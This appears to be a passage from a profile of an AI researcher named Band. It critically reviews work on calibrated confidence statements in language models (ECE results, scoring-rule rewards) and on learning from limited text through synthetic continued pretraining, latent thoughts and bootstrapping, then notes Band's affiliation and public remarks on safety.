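| Llama 2, trained for accuracy | 63.3% | 0.367 | 0.359 | 0.439 | 0.620 |
| Llama 2, summary prompting | 61.4% | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.476 |
| Llama 2, after summary distillation | 61.0% | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.313 | 0.389 |
| Llama 2, after reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.213 | 0.342 |
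| GPT-4, summary prompting | 80.4% | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.225 | 0.281 |

The drop in ECE from 0.367 to 0.108 on TriviaQA makes the method look better than it is. The accuracy-trained model's answers included no confidence levels, so the researchers counted them as 100% confident, which makes the model's ECE equal to its error rate (1 − 0.633 = 0.367). This is reasonable, since human readers also took its text as certain, but it means the model could lower its ECE only by making fewer mistakes. Adding "I am 63% sure" to every answer would have brought its ECE close to zero.

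The calibrated model did better than that. Its stated confidence covered a wide range, and accuracy rose along with it.

The three versions of Llama that state their confidence make a fairer comparison. ECE fell from 0.257 with prompting to 0.166 after summary distillation and 0.108 after reinforcement learning. This last step also raised accuracy by almost four points. The final model was about as well calibrated as a much slower procedure in which Claude summarized eight new Llama paragraphs for every test question (0.112).

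Human readers gave similar results on 1,008 TriviaQA questions. ECE was 0.404 for the accuracy-trained model, 0.163 after summary distillation and 0.116 after reinforcement learning. This similarity is good evidence that Llama had not merely learned to exploit the surrogate reader.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how people would use such a model. The researchers told the readers to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, so readers often had to find the right number and copy it. The researchers also picked the 15 best performers from 117 crowdworkers and later removed five whose answers agreed too little with Claude's. A doctor would combine the text with their own knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show that the resulting forecasts would be calibrated.

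### Weaker calibration on unfamiliar subjects

The model did well on Jeopardy, whose questions also test general knowledge, but ECE doubled to 0.213 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions written by experts, the model got only 38.9% right and ECE reached 0.342, an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. As with the retina models, confidence was least dependable on unfamiliar data. This is a serious weakness because medicine was one of the settings that motivated the work.

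A small model can match GPT-4's calibration on trivia, which is impressive. But on the biomedical questions in BioASQ, GPT-4 with summary prompting was better calibrated (ECE 0.281) and far more accurate (61.4%), with no training for calibration.

In the hardest test, the model wrote short biographies of 500 people, which it had not been trained to do. Claude split the biographies into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. It also converted phrases such as "likely" (75%) and "doubtful" (10%) into probabilities, using a table from a 1990 study. The test covers all the factual claims in a paragraph, including the kind that the training reward did not measure.

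The calibrated model's ECE was 0.266, compared with 0.301 after summary distillation alone and 0.601 for the accuracy-trained model. GPT-4 reached 0.210 when the researchers simply asked it to indicate uncertainty with probabilities. Band and colleagues say their result confirms that the model makes calibrated statements throughout a text. That seems too generous for an average gap of 27 points between confidence and accuracy, though it is a large improvement on the accuracy-trained model. The calibrated model's claims were also more often correct (46.8% against 39.9%), which the researchers attribute to its tendency to write less precise claims.

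They mention three other limitations. It is unclear how closely people and models agree on ambiguous phrases such as "fairly sure". Trivia datasets are a stand-in for the questions people face when making decisions. The training requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to models offered only as online services.

### Scoring every claim

Other researchers soon examined individual claims more closely. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven language models and compared one confidence score for a whole response with a separate score for each claim. Models that looked well calibrated on whole responses did worse on single claims, probably in part because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged. This supports the worry about checking each paragraph with only one question.

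In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Their reward also uses a logarithmic score, but it covers all the sentences, which fixes the main gap in the 2024 reward. They argue that software can process a number more easily than confidence phrases inside the text and can, for example, remove all sentences that score below 7.

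When Llama 3 8B wrote biographies, the two reinforcement learning versions of LoVeC had calibration errors of 6% and 11%. These figures are not comparable with Band's 27%, because the model was newer and the researchers scored sentences on a graded scale of truth. Zhang and colleagues left Band's method out of their comparison because, they argued, confidence phrases don't suit automated evaluation. This is a weak reason, since the 2024 biography test had used Claude to evaluate such phrases automatically.

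The 2025 paper *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* also argues that hedged text is hard to use in later tasks. It treats an uncertain statement as a set of possible answers. The method trades off specificity against the chance of being correct, since a larger set is less specific but more likely to contain the truth.

These objections apply mainly when another program uses the text. For a person, "75% *Treasure Island*, 15% *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*" is easy to understand and more informative than a single score for the sentence.

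### Calibrated confidence in reasoning models

Researchers have also applied proper scoring rules to *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train these models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer the same reward as admitting ignorance.

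Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model for an answer and a confidence $q$ and subtracted the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2, \qquad c = 1 \text{ if the answer is right and } 0 \text{ if it is wrong}$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the best confidence to report is $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This reward grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

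The logarithmic score would not work here. If the model gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Band's method avoids this problem because it scores the probability of the right answer, which comes from the dataset, rather than the probability of the answer the model chose.

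On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the new reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so calibration improved there too but was again worse outside the training data.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to improve on this by asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their reward penalizes a gap between the two confidence levels when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, trained this way on mathematics, had an ECE of 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.20 for the method of Damani and colleagues. On mathematics, their method also recovered most of the accuracy that the older method had lost.

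Even so, in the other subjects, both methods gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 54% of the time, where 50% would be random. The confidence was closer to the model's overall accuracy but did little to help users decide which answers to trust. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 69% for RL-ARC and 66% for the older method.

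## Learning more from limited text, and Band's present role and public views (2024 to 2026)

Band's calibrated version of Llama 2 got most of the biomedical questions wrong. Better calibration would help users see when its answers were likely to be wrong, without adding to its medical knowledge. In 2024 Band turned to how language models acquire knowledge and how they could learn more from the same amount of text.

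Language models need far more text than people do. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, note that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading open models had trained on 15 trillion. To learn a fact, a model must be trained on it hundreds or thousands of times, in different forms. Even then, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, a problem known as the *reversal curse*.

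This is a problem for a company's internal documents or a new field of research, where a fact may appear only once. Models do well at linear algebra because lecture notes, online discussions and code present the same ideas in many ways. A new area of mathematics with a few textbooks offers much less variety.

The usual way to teach a model a subject is *continued pretraining*, which means training an existing model further on new text. Zitong Yang and Band, who contributed equally to the paper, tried to make this work with 1.3 million tokens. The earlier projects the paper lists used at least 15 billion, about ten thousand times as many. Yang and Band's co-authors were Shuangping Li, Emmanuel Candès and Tatsunori Hashimoto.

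### Turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

Their solution was to have a language model write a much larger set of texts about the same documents, and to train on those. The method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. GPT-4 receives the document again with two or three of these entities and writes about how they relate to each other in it.

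One of the documents is a magazine article about American dentistry. Its entities include fluoride and enamel, so one of the new texts discusses how the article connects the two. Thirty entities would give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, each needing a different text. Repeated requests to rephrase an article lack this source of variety.

The source documents were 265 articles and short books, mostly too obscure for existing models to have learned much about them. EntiGraph turned them into 455 million tokens of text, 350 times the original amount. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, mixed with some general web text, then tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the documents. The "without documents" column shows the results when models could not consult the documents while answering.

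| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the original documents | 38.2% | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

Training directly on the documents made the model slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating such a narrow set of texts many times may have damaged its general ability in English.

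Plain rephrasing did not solve the problem either. The researchers generated paraphrases at three levels of difficulty, but accuracy rose much more slowly than with the same amount of EntiGraph text. They stopped at 38 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what 455 million tokens of paraphrases would have achieved, though the slow trend makes it unlikely that the paraphrases would have matched EntiGraph.

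"Synthetic continued pretraining" emphasizes that training with EntiGraph gave Llama 80% of the gain it got from having the documents available (16.7 points out of 20.9). This is a good result for a model working from memory, but not a strong reason to replace document search. The search system found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, and Llama with search but no EntiGraph training still beat the EntiGraph model without search. Combining the two added only about two points to search alone. Training may make more sense when a company expects a huge number of questions about the same documents, since it pays for training once and can then use much shorter prompts.

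### Did the model learn from the documents or from GPT-4?

GPT-4 is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so its texts might have improved Llama's answers by passing on GPT-4's own knowledge. In the first version of the paper, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) argued that this could not explain the whole result, because the trained Llama beat GPT-4 when both answered without the documents. This argument is only partly convincing, because GPT-4 had the documents when it wrote the training texts, and with them it could answer 86% of the questions.

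The published version includes a better test, in which the researchers replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much weaker model, and generated 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower overall, but as the amount of text increased, it rose at the same rate as with GPT-4. The method therefore works better with a strong model but doesn't depend on one.

The synthetic text may also contain invented facts. The researchers checked 150 random sentences from it and found that about half were subjective and nearly all the rest were correct. They warn that GPT-4 might make more mistakes with harder material, such as a complex research paper.

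The new knowledge was also useful beyond multiple-choice questions. After some training in following instructions, the model could summarize an article given only its title and author. When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model added more of the article's main points and only a few more false claims, while the version trained on the original documents mostly added false claims.

### Why the gains level off

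Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Yang and colleagues expect this growth to stop eventually, because EntiGraph rearranges the information in the documents without adding to it.

They illustrate this with a simplified mathematical model in which entities are points and each stated relation is an arrow from one point to another. A language model trained on the documents memorizes only these arrows. At each step, EntiGraph picks a random ordered pair $(x, y)$. If a path of arrows leads from $x$ to $y$, it adds direct arrows from $x$ to $y$ and to every point along the way. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

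For example, suppose the documents contain only the relations A→B, B→C and C→D. Four entities have 12 possible ordered relations, so the language model starts with 3 of 12, or 25%. EntiGraph can add A→C, B→D and A→D, but no path leads backward, so accuracy can never exceed 6 of 12, or 50%.

Some relations take longer to find. Picking either (A, C) or (A, D) adds A→C, so each step has a 2 in 12 chance of finding it. The chance is only 1 in 12 for each of the other two. After $t$ steps, expected accuracy is:

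$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\left[1 - \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{10}{12}\right)^t - \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^t\right]$$

This gives 43% after 12 steps and 48% after 24. On average, half of the steps pick a pair with no path and add nothing, and a growing share of the rest only repeat relations the model has already learned.

The general formula for a large set of entities has the same shape:

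$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left[1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1 - a_k)^t\right]$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the documents state, and $C$ sets how much accuracy can still grow through deduction. Each $a_k$ is the chance of finding a relation of kind $k$ in one step, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of relations of that kind. Accuracy grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and stops growing when EntiGraph has added everything that follows from the documents.

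The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but this is fairly weak support for the theory because the formula has enough adjustable parameters to fit many smooth curves. Accuracy was also still rising at 455 million tokens, so nobody has observed the plateau. The basic argument for a ceiling is more convincing than the exact curve. If a fact doesn't follow from the documents, writing more about them won't supply it unless the writer brings in outside knowledge.

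### Reconstructing the reasoning behind a text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) deliberately brought in such knowledge in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. Yangjun Ruan was first author and Band second, with Chris Maddison and Hashimoto as joint advisers. The paper starts from the observation that a finished text leaves out much of the thinking that produced it. A mathematician may write that a step is necessary without explaining why, and a human reader works out the reason. The researchers wanted a model to do the same during training.

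They split each document into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, GPT-4o-mini wrote a *latent thought* containing the missing background knowledge and reasoning. In one example, a web page has an instruction to center data before principal component analysis, a statistical method. The latent thought adds the reason, which is that uncentered data would give a misleading picture of the direction in which the data vary most.

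The model then trained on the thoughts together with the original text, in an order set by a coin flip. It learned to use reasoning to predict the text when the thought came first, and to infer the reasoning from the text when the thought came second. Special markers identified the thoughts.

The main experiment used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Every version trained on 8 billion tokens in total, so most versions went through the same material several times. MATH consists of competition problems, GSM8K of school word problems, and MMLU-STEM of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions.

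| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% | 31.4% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% | 34.5% |
| Original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

Training on latent thoughts even beat training on about 17 times as many original pages. But this comparison overstates how much more the model learned from the pages themselves, because GPT-4o-mini had added mathematical reasoning of its own. The paraphrases with added reasoning are a fairer comparison, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Training on latent thoughts scored 6 points higher than training on these paraphrases on MATH and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K.

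Much of this advantage came from keeping the thoughts separate from the text. The trained model normally wrote its reasoning between the special markers before answering a test question. When the researchers made it reason in ordinary text, its MATH score fell to 20.3%, only a point above the score from the reasoning paraphrases. The method seems to teach a useful habit of reasoning at least as much as the content of the pages.

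### Repeating the process with the improved model

If GPT-4o-mini writes all the thoughts, its ability limits what the trained model can learn. Yang and colleagues had noted the same weakness in the first version of the EntiGraph paper, where they left training a model on text it generates itself to future work. Ruan and colleagues tried this with a procedure called Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts (BoLT).

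The researchers first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of web pages with thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini. The trained model then generated thoughts for a separate set of 1.92 billion tokens. The researchers trained a new copy of TinyLlama on the result and used it to generate the thoughts for the next round.

A model has no obvious reason to improve by training on its own output, so the researchers added a selection step. The model wrote four candidate thoughts $Z$ for each chunk of text $X$ and gave each one a weight:

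$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

The numerator is large when the thought is plausible on its own and makes the text easier to predict. The denominator is the probability that the model would write this thought after seeing the text, so the formula lowers the weight of obvious thoughts. The procedure then picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If two candidates have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, it picks the first 75% of the time.

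MATH scores improved for three rounds and then leveled off. When the researchers also trained each model on the MATH practice problems before testing it, the gains continued through the fourth round. BoLT models did better than models trained for the same number of tokens on the original pages. Generating eight candidates worked better than generating four, so using more computation to write thoughts can partly make up for a shortage of text.

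In a more realistic version, one model learned from a series of new datasets. It did better when the latest model wrote the thoughts for the next dataset than when an earlier one kept writing them, and the difference grew over time.

The experiments support self-improvement, but only in a narrow setting. They covered one small model and mostly mathematical text, and BoLT still needed GPT-4o-mini to get started. GSM8K scores also fell over successive rounds, although they stayed above those of the models trained on original pages. Ruan and colleagues think so much mathematics may have weakened the model's understanding of ordinary language, which it needs for word problems. The drop disappeared after training on similar problems. Ruan and colleagues also warn that training a model on its own text at scale may amplify its biases.

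### The latest paper and Band's present role

In *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Singh, Band and Adeli tried to get more from a fixed amount of computation by making the model larger as its training text became harder. In the main version, a network grew from 8 to 16 layers in four stages, while the text shifted from high-school to graduate level. Each time, the new layers trained alone first so they would not disrupt what the older ones had learned. With a budget equivalent to 20 billion tokens, a model with about a billion parameters averaged 42.3% on five language and reasoning tests, compared with 38.4% for ordinary training on text in random order and 39.7% for a full-size network given the easier text first. In a smaller experiment, growing the network without ordering the text lowered the average from 37.4% to 34.2%, while doing both raised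 it to 39.1%. The combination therefore seems to matter, but the gains are modest and the researchers have not tested it on larger models.

This paper first appeared in June 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it in 2026. A search found no newer paper by Band. The 2026 version lists Band at Stanford University, which is the most recent first-hand evidence of an affiliation. A Stanford Engineering profile still online in May 2026 called Band a PhD candidate, but its text is undated and describes the earlier work on overconfidence as current. Neither source shows whether Band had finished the PhD by December 2026.

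### Public statements about safety

In the second year of the PhD, Band's personal website gave a long-term goal of building "frontier AI systems that safely and legibly advance scientific knowledge". "Legibly" probably means in a way that people can follow and check.

Band's other public remarks about safety are mostly about reliability, including the wish to give models "more humility". In the Stanford Engineering profile, Band expressed particular interest in applying machine learning to health care, energy and climate change. Band also called the technology an "amplifier" for other inventions, such as artificial hearts and new fuel cells.

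A limited search, which did not cover social media or recorded talks, found no statement by Band on catastrophic risks from AI or on regulation. The technical papers are not a sound basis for guessing Band's position on either.
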